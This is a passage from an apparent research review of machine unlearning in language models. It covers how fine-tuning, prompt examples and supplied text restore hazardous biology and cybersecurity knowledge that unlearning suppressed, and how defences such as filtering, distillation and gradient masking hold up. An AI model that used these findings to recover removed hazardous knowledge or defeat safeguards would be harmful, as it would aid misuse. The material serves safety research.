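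q = (tokens for the unlearned model) / (tokens for the never-trained reference)

If q is 1, the unlearned model has no head start, as removal requires. If q is 0.1, it needs only a tenth as much training as a model that never knew the subject. The same formula, rearranged, splits relearning speed into its two causes:

tokens for the unlearned model = q · (tokens for the never-trained reference)

If larger models are simply better learners, the reference needs fewer tokens and q stays the same, whereas q falls if unlearning leaves more knowledge behind in larger models.

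Suppose a never-trained 7B model needs 100M tokens to reach the target and the unlearned 7B model needs 20M, so q is 0.2. Suppose also that a never-trained 70B model needs 50M tokens. If the unlearned 70B model needs 10M, it relearns twice as fast as the unlearned 7B model, but q is still 0.2, so the unlearning was no shallower. If it needs only 2.5M, it relearns eight times as fast. The larger model's faster learning accounts for a factor of two, and the drop in q from 0.2 to 0.05 accounts for the remaining factor of four.

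Another advantage of the ratio q is that it is the same whether relearning is measured in tokens, steps, compute or share, because two models of the same size with about the same amount of pretraining have the same conversion between these units. Since RMU's share fell faster with size than the share for any of the filtered models, q must have fallen too, whichever filtered model is the reference. Rathi and Radford's firmest result about size is that RMU weakened relative to filtering between 61M and 1.8B parameters by more than better learning can explain.

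How far q had fallen by 1.8B depends on the reference:

| Reference model at 1.8B | q for RMU |
| --- | --- |
| Document filtering | 0.67 |
| Token loss masking | 0.33 |
| Token removal | 0.08 |

None of these models is a perfect never-trained reference. Document filtering misses medical passages inside documents about other things, and a loss-masked model still reads medical text as context. Both references therefore have some head start, which makes q too high. Token removal may err in the opposite direction. The model rarely sees words that occur almost only in medicine, so fine-tuning has to teach it those words as well as the facts. The token-removal model is still the closest to one that never saw the material, so 0.08 is probably the best of the three estimates. But the estimates differ almost ninefold, so a value of q means little unless the researchers also say how they made the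 reference.

Damage from unlearning can also distort the ratio. A damaged model may need some fine-tuning to work normally again before it can start relearning the forgotten subject. This raises q and makes suppression look more like removal. The effect was probably small for RMU here, given how quickly the excess loss disappeared, but it could be large for a method like gradient ascent (GA).

For invented facts, making a never-trained reference takes little compute, even with a larger model. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used such a reference in a relearning test on Llama 2 with TOFU's invented authors. After GA, NPO or training to answer "I don't know", the model quickly regained the forgotten answers when fine-tuned on the forget set. The paper's own method, DareU, slowed relearning, but not as much as retraining without those authors did. This suggests that q was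 below 1 for all the methods. Repeating the test on several model sizes from one family would show directly whether q changes with size, at least for facts learned in fine-tuning.

### Why RMU may have lost ground

Rathi and Radford applied RMU to three layers at every model size, which could explain part of the trend. Following Li and colleagues, they changed only the middle layer and the two before it. Those layers make up three-sevenths of their seven-layer 61M model but less than a tenth of their 32-layer 1.8B model. The larger model therefore kept a much larger share of its original weights, along with any medical knowledge stored in them.

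Rathi and Radford also used the same scaling factor, c = 20, and the same retain weight for every model size. The activation at each token has 448 numbers in the 61M model and 2,048 in the 1.8B model. If the individual numbers stay about the same size, the activation vector's norm is roughly twice as large in the larger model, so a fixed c pushes it less strongly relative to its size. They trained for 1,000 steps, well past the point where the forget loss began to level off, so a lack of training time doesn't explain why the larger models fell short. Longer training doesn't compensate for a target that is too close to the original activations, or for layers that the method never changes.

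A small experiment could test both explanations by having RMU change the same fraction of layers at each model size, setting c in proportion to the length of the original activations, and measuring q again. If q then stays level across sizes, the problem lies in how people apply RMU to larger models. If q still falls, knowledge may well be harder to remove from larger models with this kind of method, whatever the settings. For now, the trend describes RMU with fixed settings and may not apply to other unlearning methods. Rathi and Radford tested only RMU, which they chose because an earlier comparison had placed it among the most effective and robust methods.

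Rathi and Radford cite one related result at a larger size. In earlier work on a 6.9B model, filtering was about ten times as robust to fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after pretraining. This is similar to RMU's thirteenfold disadvantage against token removal at 1.8B, but the two studies covered different subjects and used different kinds of filtering, so the figures don't establish a trend.

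### WMDP from 3B to 32B

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ran relearning tests on larger models and on WMDP itself, though they mainly aimed to map how unlearning changes a model internally. They applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.2-3B, Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, using LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) for all but one method. They then fine-tuned 11 of the 12 unlearned versions of each model in the same way, with five passes through 50 documents from the forget set, and measured how much WMDP accuracy rose, averaged over biology and cybersecurity.

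Among versions of the 8B model that had not collapsed, fine-tuning restored the most WMDP accuracy where unlearning had looked most effective. Adaptive RMU had brought accuracy closest to random guessing, and fine-tuning raised it by 30.2 points. The rise was 27.4 points after RMU, 17.3 after SimNPO, 15.9 after NPO and 5.9 after direct preference optimisation, which had barely lowered accuracy.

All five versions recovered almost completely, ending with biology accuracy between 68.7% and 69.8%, compared with 69.8% for the original model. The more accuracy a method had removed, the more the model could regain, so adaptive RMU's larger recovery does not show that it is the least robust of the five. Ataee and Triantafillou also found that recovery was greater for methods that had changed the 8B model's internal sensitivity to forget-set text more, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Much of that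 correlation may reflect how much accuracy each method had removed.

For comparing sizes, the share of the lost accuracy that came back is more useful than the gain. This table gives the points lost in unlearning and the points regained, with the share in brackets:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 18.3, 18.1 (99%) | 28.1, 27.8 (99%) | 27.6, 27.4 (99%) |
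| Adaptive RMU | 25.2, 24.5 (97%) | 1.3, 1.2 (too small to judge) | 30.8, 30.2 (98%) |
| NPO | 17.0, 15.4 (91%) | 12.8, 9.2 (72%) | 16.8, 15.9 (95%) |
| SimNPO | 16.8, 13.5 (80%) | 11.9, 11.1 (93%) | 18.3, 17.3 (95%) |

The 8B model regained more points than the 3B model with every method in the table, mostly because it had lost more to begin with. After RMU, all three models recovered 99% of what they had lost, so the fine-tuning budget was too large to show which recovered fastest. After NPO and SimNPO, the 8B Llama recovered a slightly larger share of its loss than the 3B one. This might be an effect of size, but the difference is between half a point and four points of accuracy, and Zephyr-7B's low recovery after NPO doesn't fit the pattern.

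Ataee and Triantafillou tested only one amount of fine-tuning and note that a stronger test would recover more knowledge from every version. A weaker test would be more useful for comparing speeds. With five documents instead of 50, for example, some models might recover only part of the knowledge, and their scores would then show which had relearned faster.

A comparison also needs similar starting points. Xiao and colleagues point out that the gain from fine-tuning is hard to interpret when methods begin at different accuracies. They saved a version of the model after every pass of unlearning, ran the recovery test on each, and compared versions with nearly identical accuracy on the forgotten facts. The same approach would work across model sizes if researchers matched the fraction of knowledge lost, since larger models usually begin with more. The data should also stay the same, because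 Feng and colleagues found that the number of examples needed for relearning depends partly on how the format of the relearning data relates to that of the unlearning data.

*BLADE* (2026) also fine-tunes 1B and 3B models that had unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors, giving each a fixed budget of one pass through the forget set. This weakened the unlearning from both the paper's own method and a rival called PDU. However, the forget set contains the answers, so without a comparison model that hadn't seen it before, the test can't show whether unlearning left more knowledge behind at 3B than at 1B.

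### A 32B model with almost nothing to relearn

Most of the methods had no visible effect on the WMDP scores of Qwen3-32B, which is much closer than the other models to those that raise concern. The original model scored 81.5% in biology and 60.1% in cybersecurity, and after RMU it scored 83.0% and 60.8%. Adaptive RMU lowered the scores slightly, to 74.5% and 56.5%, but fine-tuning then fully reversed the drop. The only method that lowered the scores to the level of random guessing also reduced MMLU accuracy to 24%, so the model had collapsed.

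Fine-tuning raised the WMDP accuracy of the RMU version by only 0.1 points because RMU had not lowered that accuracy in the first place. In a table of recoveries, such a small gain could be mistaken for evidence that unlearning lasts better in large models.

The settings are a more likely cause of this failure than the model's size. Ataee and Triantafillou used a scaling factor of 6.5 and a retain weight of 1,200 for RMU on all four models. Li and colleagues used those values for Zephyr-7B, but a far higher scaling factor for Yi-34B. Adaptive RMU adjusts its target to the model, but in Ataee and Triantafillou's study it also did almost nothing on Zephyr-7B, where biology accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 63.9%. Dang and colleagues had made it work well on that model with a multiplier of 5, whereas Ataee and Triantafillou used 3, and there may have been other differences. The 32B model was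 also the only one Ataee and Triantafillou had to compress to 4-bit precision to fit into memory.

Ten of its 12 unlearned versions scored higher in biology than the original model, all by between 1.3 and 1.6 points. Ten different methods of making a model forget biology are unlikely to each raise its score by nearly the same amount, so the original may have been tested under slightly different conditions.

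Multiple-choice accuracy also didn't reflect large changes in the 32B model. After adaptive RMU, its perplexity on the forget set, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, had risen by three orders of magnitude, yet the model still answered about three-quarters of the biology questions correctly. After GA, its perplexity on Wikipedia text was roughly ten times as high as before, but its MMLU accuracy hadn't fallen. Relearning in this model might therefore have been measurable with a test based on predicting text, even though it wasn't with the WMDP questions.

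### When fine-tuning repairs a broken model

Gradient ascent (GA) made Zephyr-7B collapse, with accuracy falling to 24.7% in biology, 24.3% in cybersecurity and 26.3% on general questions from MMLU. Fine-tuning then raised its WMDP accuracy by 16.5 points. Gradient difference left the same model with almost identical scores, but the same fine-tuning raised its WMDP accuracy by only 0.3 points.

After unlearning with GA or gradient difference, the models had lost the ability to answer questions on any subject. Fine-tuning on 50 documents apparently repaired the GA model but not the gradient difference model, much as maths problems revived a collapsed 8B model in the course project described earlier. Judged by WMDP accuracy alone, the GA model would therefore seem to relearn quickly and the other barely at all. The recovered answers were probably in the weights all along, since so few documents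 can't have taught the model so much. But the test measured how quickly the model could work again, which depends on the kind of damage as well as on how much hazardous knowledge was left.

Llama-3.1-8B unlearned with GA regained no WMDP accuracy after fine-tuning, but this isn't evidence that the knowledge was removed, because the model was still broken. In Ataee and Triantafillou's tests, it answered 26.8% of general questions correctly before fine-tuning and 28.7% afterwards, compared with 65.7% for the original model. GA did less damage to the 3B Llama, whose general accuracy fell from 54.5% to 40.5%, and whose WMDP accuracy rose by 3.7 points after fine-tuning. Without the general scores, a researcher comparing these two models could conclude that GA makes forgetting more permanent as models grow, when it had only done more damage to the larger one.

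## Recovering knowledge from examples in the prompt

Fine-tuning restores knowledge by changing a model's weights, so it requires either a copy of the weights or a service that lets customers train the model. Prompting requires neither, so any user can put text before a question, and that text may restore the knowledge that unlearning removed.

### Learning without a change to the weights

In in-context learning, a model picks up a task or a fact from its prompt and uses it in the answer, while its weights stay the same. *In-Context Unlearning* (2023) describes the usual set-up, in which the prompt contains an optional instruction, a few worked examples and then the new case. If a user gives a model ten film reviews labelled "good" or "bad" and then an unlabelled one, the model will normally add the label. A plain description of the task or a passage of facts can work too. The prompt affects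 only the model's activations, so the model starts the next conversation without what it picked up.

### Supplying knowledge and cueing it

A prompt supplies knowledge if it contains the answer or enough material to work it out. It cues knowledge if it contains neither but gets the model to produce something still stored in its weights. A correct answer after a cue is evidence that unlearning suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it, but if the prompt supplied the knowledge, the model may only be using the text it was given.

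Suppose a model was trained to forget where six invented novelists were born. If the prompt gives the birthplaces of five and the model then names the sixth's, the weights probably still stored that fact, because the model could not have inferred it from the other five. A correct answer is not evidence of stored knowledge if the prompt states the sixth birthplace, since the model can copy it.

The control is therefore to test facts that are absent from the prompt and can't be inferred from it. Deeb and Roger applied the same idea to fine-tuning by training on some facts and testing others. Examples can also help by showing the model the question format, so researchers should give the same prompt to a reference model that was never trained on those facts.

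In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) put five or ten examples about hazardous biology in the prompt and tested models on 95 questions about other facts. With five examples, the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.7% and a version unlearned with NPO scored 51.1%. The similar scores probably don't show that the examples restored lost knowledge. The researchers had stopped every unlearning method once it changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount, and NPO had barely reduced the biology knowledge by then. Measuring recovery requires the score without the examples as well as the score with them.

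In tests from *RepSelect* and *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), prompts that didn't contain the answers recovered knowledge from some unlearned models but not others.

### Why removal can't guarantee safe behaviour

A cue works only if unlearning left something behind. Supplying the knowledge can work even if it left nothing, and Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, made this the basis of an argument against relying on unlearning to control hazardous knowledge. The best any unlearning method can do is produce the model that would have come from training without the material. But that model can still learn from its prompt. Someone who puts the missing material there should get roughly the answers that the original model would have given:

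M(x) ≈ M̂(prompt + x)

Here M is the original model, M̂ is the unlearned one and x is a request about the removed subject. Shumailov and colleagues call the process "ununlearning".

The prompt may not even need to contain all of the missing knowledge. In their example, a model understands a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still needs "cat", "big" and "striped" for other purposes, so a user can define a new word as "a big striped cat" and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" as well would damage what the model knows about zebras. They argue that the same applies to knowledge about weapons, because a model that can answer school chemistry questions still has much of the knowledge it would need to understand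 a description of a dangerous substance.

None of this means the unlearning failed, because a prompt that supplies the knowledge helps a model never trained on it just as much. A model can therefore pass every test of removal and still give harmful help. Shumailov and colleagues exempt privacy from their argument for a similar reason. If the aim is for the model to hold no record of a person, it doesn't matter that a user can type the record into the prompt.

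Their main remedy is to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They concede that filters have limits too, since the same request can be harmless in one context and harmful in another. Filtering is also mostly unavailable for open-weight models. Developers could instead train a model to refuse a subject however the prompt introduces it. But they would have to foresee the harmful uses, users could split a request into harmless-looking parts, and someone might learn from a refusal which recipe is worth pursuing.

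The weakest part of the argument is the ≈ sign, which represents the assumption that a model uses material in the prompt about as well as material it learned in training. *UnUnlearning* contains no experiments that show this. The assumption is easy to believe for a single fact but much less obvious for a subject that takes several textbooks to learn.

### Filtered models with the text in front of them

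O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9B-parameter models from scratch on 550B tokens, with and without text about dual-use biology. Their stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtered models are well suited to testing the argument because they come close to the perfect unlearning that Shumailov and colleagues imagine, and these models had also resisted far more fine-tuning than models with earlier safeguards.

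O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the scientific papers in the WMDP biology forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. An expert was meant to know the answer without the abstract, and a nonexpert to find the question hard without it but trivial with it. The models being tested then took the test "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with a passage containing the answer.

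In the open-book test, where the prompt supplied the facts, the filtered models performed well, as the unfiltered one did. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights but left the models able to use them. In a second test on the same models, the prompt instead held 16 question-and-answer pairs on the subject that didn't overlap with the test questions. The filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered one, so the examples weren't enough to make up for the missing facts.

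This confirms only the easy part of Shumailov and colleagues' argument, since the open-book questions mostly required a model to find an answer in a short passage. They didn't test whether it could combine several sources or draw a conclusion that no source stated, which is closer to what someone planning an attack would want from it.

### Models that can't use what they are given

O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the filtered models. Like RMU, this method scrambles a model's activations when they relate to the target subject. It made the models less likely to answer correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. However, no combination of safeguards they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

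Some unlearning methods have the same effect by accident. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) made two models unlearn 5% of TOFU's invented authors, then asked the models about those authors with and without the correct answer in the prompt. An AI judge scored the replies from 0 to 1. The UNDIAL method in the table trains the model towards adjusted predictions in which the forgotten answer is less likely.

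| Method | Gemma-2B, question only | Gemma-2B, answer supplied | Qwen3-8B, question only | Qwen3-8B, answer supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

After NPO or UNDIAL, the models could usually still use an unlearned fact when a passage in the prompt supplied it. After RMU they almost never could, and they often produced gibberish. This is probably because RMU scrambles the activations on a subject whether the subject appears in the question or in a helpful passage above the question.

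Peng and colleagues treat this as a defect because they are concerned with privacy and copyright, where a user should still be able to ask about a document they have provided. They added a third term to the loss that keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's whenever the prompt supplies the fact. With that term, RMU's scores with the answer supplied rose to 0.99 on Gemma-2B and 0.97 on Qwen3-8B, while its scores on the question alone stayed at 0.01. A developer can evidently stop a model from recalling a fact without stopping it from using that fact when the prompt supplies it.

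A developer might want to remove both a model's hazardous knowledge and its ability to understand such material in a prompt, but the model then couldn't help a vaccine researcher summarise a paper. Fine-tuning also easily undoes RMU, so anyone with the weights could probably restore both the knowledge and the model's ability to read about biology.

*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) comes closer to the tiger example, because it gave models hints instead of answers. The models had unlearned well-known algorithms. For 9 of the 20 algorithms, none of the three models evaluated succeeded without hints. With fairly explicit hints, unlearned versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct did better on average than the original model. On Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a route through a network that uses every link exactly once, they succeeded 18.8% of the time and the original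 never did. Leftover memory is a poor explanation, since the original model had at least as much of it. The unlearned versions seem to have worked from the hints, perhaps because the extra training had made them better at following instructions of this kind.

### Whether larger models recover more

Larger models have generally learned more from their prompts. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022) cites work on GPT-3 from 2020, and on other large models soon after, which found that in-context learning improved with model size and the amount of training text. This suggests that a larger model should recover more from the same prompt after the same unlearning.

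The prediction is more plausible for some kinds of prompt than for others. When the prompt contains the answer, a larger model has almost no room to do better, because Gemma-2B already scored 0.98 or 0.99 after all three methods with Peng and colleagues' extra term. Size should matter more when the model has to connect several passages or reason from a description. For cues, the result also depends on how much knowledge is left in the weights, because a model can't recover a fact that is no longer there, however well it uses the prompt. Krishnan and colleagues' larger models kept more of the biographies they had supposedly unlearned, so there would be more for a cue to recover, but none of those models had more than 210M parameters.

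The study closest to a test across model sizes used reworded questions, not examples in the prompt. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) made OPT-2.7B and three Llama models, with 7B, 8B and 13B parameters, unlearn the Harry Potter books or facts about US senators. They used two methods. WHP trains the model to continue forget-set text in a generic way, and the other method combines gradient ascent (GA) with a penalty for drifting from the original model on other text. For each subject, they asked 300 questions directly and again in other wordings with the same content. The table gives the share of correct answers to the direct questions and to one of the rewordings.

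| Subject and method | 2.7B | 7B | 8B | 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harry Potter, WHP | 7.0% → 13.7% | 11.7% → 12.7% | 25.3% → 37.0% | 23.7% → 18.3% |
| Harry Potter, GA | 4.3% → 20.7% | 9.0% → 25.3% | 16.0% → 33.0% | 16.0% → 31.7% |
| Senators, WHP | 6.0% → 5.7% | 6.0% → 8.3% | 38.0% → 43.0% | 30.3% → 48.7% |
| Senators, GA | 4.7% → 9.7% | 6.0% → 19.3% | 20.0% → 34.0% | 19.7% → 36.3% |

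Shah and colleagues divided each gain by the starting score and correlated the result with model size. For Harry Potter, larger models recovered less (−0.92 with WHP and −0.96 with GA). For the senators, larger models recovered more with WHP (+0.87), but recovery with GA was almost unrelated to size (−0.12).

These trends depend heavily on whether the gain is measured in points or relative to the starting score. With GA on Harry Potter, every model gained between 15.7 and 17 points, and the relative gain fell only because the larger models started higher. With GA on the senators, the gain in points more than tripled from the smallest model to the largest, but the relative gain showed no clear trend. With only four models, a correlation must also be stronger than about 0.95 to pass the usual test of significance, and only one of these correlations is.

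The experiment doesn't really test the prediction, because the reworded questions contained no worked examples or facts that a model could learn from. No published study seems to have given unlearned models of several sizes the same examples or passages and compared how much knowledge they recovered. O'Brien and colleagues ran their open-book test only at 6.9B, and Peng and colleagues used two models from different families.

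A direct test wouldn't take much computing. Researchers could use the four Qwen2.5 models from Di Gennaro and colleagues' TOFU experiment and train a reference model of each size on data that omits the forgotten authors. They would test the models with two kinds of prompt, one giving facts about other forgotten authors and one giving background from which a model could work out the answer in two or three steps. As with fine-tuning, comparison with the reference models would show how much of any extra gain in larger models came from better learning and how much from leftover knowledge.

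### When the user already has the knowledge

A natural objection to Shumailov and colleagues is that anyone who can put the missing knowledge into a prompt already has it. In the open-book test, for example, a nonexpert with the abstract could have answered the question without a model, so the filtered model saved little more than some reading. If hazardous knowledge always came in one clear passage, a model without it would mainly help people who could manage on their own.

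But knowledge is often scattered across many documents. Someone may have forty papers without knowing which three matter, how their results fit together or what half of the terms mean. A model given those papers can pick out the relevant ones, explain the terms and combine the results. Barez and colleagues worry that a model could combine harmless facts into a dangerous capability, and those facts may come from a prompt as well as from the model's weights. Larger models are likely to be better at this kind of work.

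The reply is weaker still when the model can search, because the user supplies only a question and the software finds the text and adds it to the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that AI agents increasingly have search tools, and they cite research in which models with access to retrieved documents often behaved unsafely. A company that serves a model can filter the search results before the model reads them, but someone who has downloaded the weights can connect any search tool.

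Removal is most useful for knowledge that is hard to find by searching, and O'Brien and colleagues limit their own concern to harmful information that is easy to find. Krishnan and colleagues found that rare facts are easier to unlearn than common ones, so unlearning may work best on the facts that are hardest to put back through a prompt. WMDP can't show whether the crucial facts about a weapon are rare in this sense, because it deliberately excludes them.

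## Methods meant to remove knowledge, and how they hold up with size

Removing knowledge can't stop a model from using text in its prompt, but it could keep hard-to-find knowledge out of published weights. RMU, NPO and similar methods don't achieve this. Researchers have tried to do better in four ways: making unlearning harder to reverse, distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network, confining the hazardous knowledge to parameters that the developer later deletes, and filtering the training data. The most durable results so far come from filtering, from confining knowledge during pretraining, and from distillation that repeats much of pretraining. Researchers have measured how results change with model size only for confinement, up to 64M parameters, and for filtering, up to 1.8B. Both trends are encouraging, but the models tested are far smaller than the ones that cause concern.

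### Unlearning the minor components

A layer's activation vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis finds these directions and ranks them by how much the activations vary along each. When Xiao and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on forget-set text, a few components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

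They then followed each component through unlearning and a relearning test. Let a₀ be the activation's position along a component in the original model, a₁ its position after unlearning and a₂ its position after relearning. The share of the change that relearning reverses is:

recovery ratio = (a₁ − a₂)/(a₁ − a₀)

A ratio of 1 means complete reversal, and 0 means none. Gradient ascent (GA) had moved the activations mainly along the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. It reversed much less of the movement along the minor components. The other unlearning losses tested showed the same pattern.

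Their explanation is that dominant components carry features that many texts share, such as topic and sentence structure. Fine-tuning on one biology text therefore pushes the activations for other biology texts the same way. Minor components carry details peculiar to a single text, so different training examples pull in different directions and largely cancel out. From a simplified model of training, Xiao and colleagues derive:

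recovery ratio ≈ 1 − e^(−c · σ² · T)

Here σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. If c · σ² is 0.1 for a dominant component, relearning reverses 95% of the change after 30 steps. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3% in the same 30 steps, and reaching 95% would take 3,000 steps. The formula assumes that the weights stay close to where they started, so it becomes less reliable as fine-tuning goes on.

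Minor component unlearning (MCU) applies this idea by subtracting the dominant components from the activations before computing the forget loss. Training can then lower the loss mainly by changing the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues added MCU to RMU and to MLP breaking, which turns the output of a layer's MLP on hazardous text away from its original direction. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from each weight update. The table gives results for cybersecurity, from the test that fine-tunes on some facts (T) and measures accuracy on others:

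| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MCU did little without CIR, and CIR accounts for most of the improvement. Together they kept accuracy fairly close to guessing after fine-tuning, and MMLU hardly fell. In biology, adding MCU to MLP breaking and CIR lowered the final accuracy from 29.7% to 26.4%, but that difference could be noise, because the original version of this test had a margin of error of about 5.5 points. A control experiment in cybersecurity gives better evidence for the mechanism. Subtracting the same number of middle-ranked or random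 directions instead of the dominant ones left accuracy after fine-tuning at about 37%, no better than with CIR alone.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiments on Qwen3-8B and Gemma2-9B, where MCU also reduced relearning. The benefit therefore isn't limited to Llama, but the three models, at 8B to 9B parameters, are too close in size to show a trend. MCU also requires choosing how many components to subtract, and a larger model might need a different number. In biology, subtracting two left accuracy at 36.7% after fine-tuning, while subtracting between four and 32 kept it at about 24% to 26%.

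### How far hardening can go

Some earlier methods designed specifically to withstand fine-tuning were among the nine that failed on an 8B Llama model in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. Several of the nine appeared to hold at a low learning rate, so resistance reported at a single rate may only reflect a poorly chosen test. MCU wasn't among the nine because it came out three months later.

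The same work shows why slow relearning doesn't prove removal. Its method, SpecDef, rescales some weights and compensates for the change elsewhere, so the model gives the same answers but becomes unstable when someone trains it. SpecDef removes no knowledge, yet with strong enough settings it blocked fine-tuning on models of up to 20B parameters. The researchers also proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo any defence of this general kind with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size, so a larger model would offer no special protection.

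### Matching outputs leaves knowledge behind

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Companies often use it to turn a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation to test whether an unlearned model with perfect behaviour would still contain the knowledge it was meant to forget.

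The researchers trained a 100M-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to match the reference's outputs on both languages until almost no difference remained. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean about as well as any unlearning method could achieve. But when they fine-tuned it on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the reference did. A randomly initialised network trained to match the same outputs relearned at close to the reference's speed. An experiment with arithmetic, in which the models were supposed to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division, gave the same result.

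The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. Distillation compares only outputs, so any change that kept the bilingual model's existing knowledge of Korean from reaching the output would lower the loss, whether or not the knowledge was removed. The fresh network started without any Korean and learned very little of it from the teacher's outputs.

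A model can behave almost exactly like one that never saw the forget set, which is the usual goal of unlearning, and still have the knowledge in its weights. Fine-tuning the original model towards that behaviour may therefore only suppress the knowledge, however closely the outputs match.

### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer normally has no reference model that was never trained on the knowledge to be removed, so Lee and colleagues tried unlearned models as teachers. They made these with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt (which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on forget-set text), then distilled each one into a new network of the same size. The students relearned more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the reference.

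How well a student resists relearning depends on the quality of its teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left its teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. MaxEnt did better on both, with 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's student resisted relearning less well than the MaxEnt teacher's student, but better than the RMU teacher itself.

The obvious drawback is that a fresh network has to learn everything again. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

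new weights = (1 − α) · (unlearned weights) + α · β · (random weights)

Setting α to 0 leaves the weights unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 turns the model into a fresh random network. Values in between shrink the old weights and mix in noise. Distillation from the undamaged copy then repairs the model's general abilities. It stopped when the student regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the training data.

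More heavily damaged models were more resistant but took longer to repair. In the language experiment, resistance grew roughly in line with compute. In the arithmetic experiment, the benefit became meaningful only when α reached about 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% as many training steps.

Counting steps leaves out the teacher's computation, and the teacher has to process all the same text. Running a model forward takes roughly a third as much arithmetic as training it on the same text, so with a teacher of equal size the total compute is closer to 80% to 107% of retraining. The method may therefore save little or no compute. It clearly spares the developer from judging every document in the pretraining data, because it needed labels for less than 0.01% of it.

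### Roger's objection

Fabien Roger, who helped design the test that trains on some facts and checks others, questioned whether unlearning before distillation saves labels, in an online exchange with some of the researchers. He argued that a developer could label the same small sample, train a classifier on it and use the classifier to mark hazardous text during ordinary distillation. The student would learn only noise, or nothing, from the marked text and would copy the original model on everything else. Roger suspects that an unlearned teacher has much the same effect, because its outputs on hazardous text are probably close to noise. If he is right, unlearning followed by distillation amounts to data filtering, with the unlearned teacher as the filter.

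The researchers replied that filtering requires predicting which text will lead to a dangerous capability, and that such capabilities can come from unexpected combinations of harmless text. With unlearning, a developer can test the model and adjust it until its behaviour is acceptable before distilling it. With filtering, the developer finds out whether it worked only after training. Roger answered that, because unlearning is shallow, acceptable behaviour in a test doesn't show that the teacher's outputs on the relevant training text are uninformative. The student learns from those outputs, so a developer would need to check them directly.

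Roger seems to be right about labels, since both schemes start from the same small sample. Testing first is a real advantage, as the researchers argue, but only to the extent that the teacher's behaviour predicts what the student will learn. Someone could settle the question by giving both schemes the same labelled sample and comparing how fast the two students relearn.

Roger also saw little reason to use UNDO with half the compute of retraining, since it adds risk to a compute-intensive process and gives less protection than a full distillation. The researchers pointed out that about 30% of the compute had given about half the robustness of filtering, a trade-off previously unavailable to developers. They also considered their relearning test very severe, because it took the best result from nine learning rates and even the reference model never trained on the forgotten arithmetic reached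 50% accuracy on it. Roger conceded that a partial run using little compute could be a useful rehearsal before a full distillation.

### Distillation at 2B

The largest model Lee and colleagues tested was Gemma-2-2B, which they evaluated on WMDP. They shrank all its weights by a quarter, added no noise, and distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. This slowed relearning in biology and cybersecurity across seven kinds of fine-tuning, whether the teacher came from MaxEnt or RMU. But accuracy on MMLU fell by 4.9 points on average, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they distilled too briefly.

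The results at 100M and 2B don't form a trend, because the smaller models went through something close to full retraining and the larger one got a brief repair. Price is the main obstacle at larger sizes, since a step that costs nearly as much as pretraining would be very expensive for a leading model. A company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one could add unlearning beforehand for little extra money, but this would protect only the small model and leave the knowledge in the large one.

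### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

Selective gradient masking (SGTM) prepares for removal while the model is still in pretraining. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a few attention heads (units that pass information between tokens) and a few MLP units in every layer for the unwanted subject. The training text falls into three groups:

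| Training text | What the developer does | Parameters that change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Discards updates to the ordinary parameters | Reserved |
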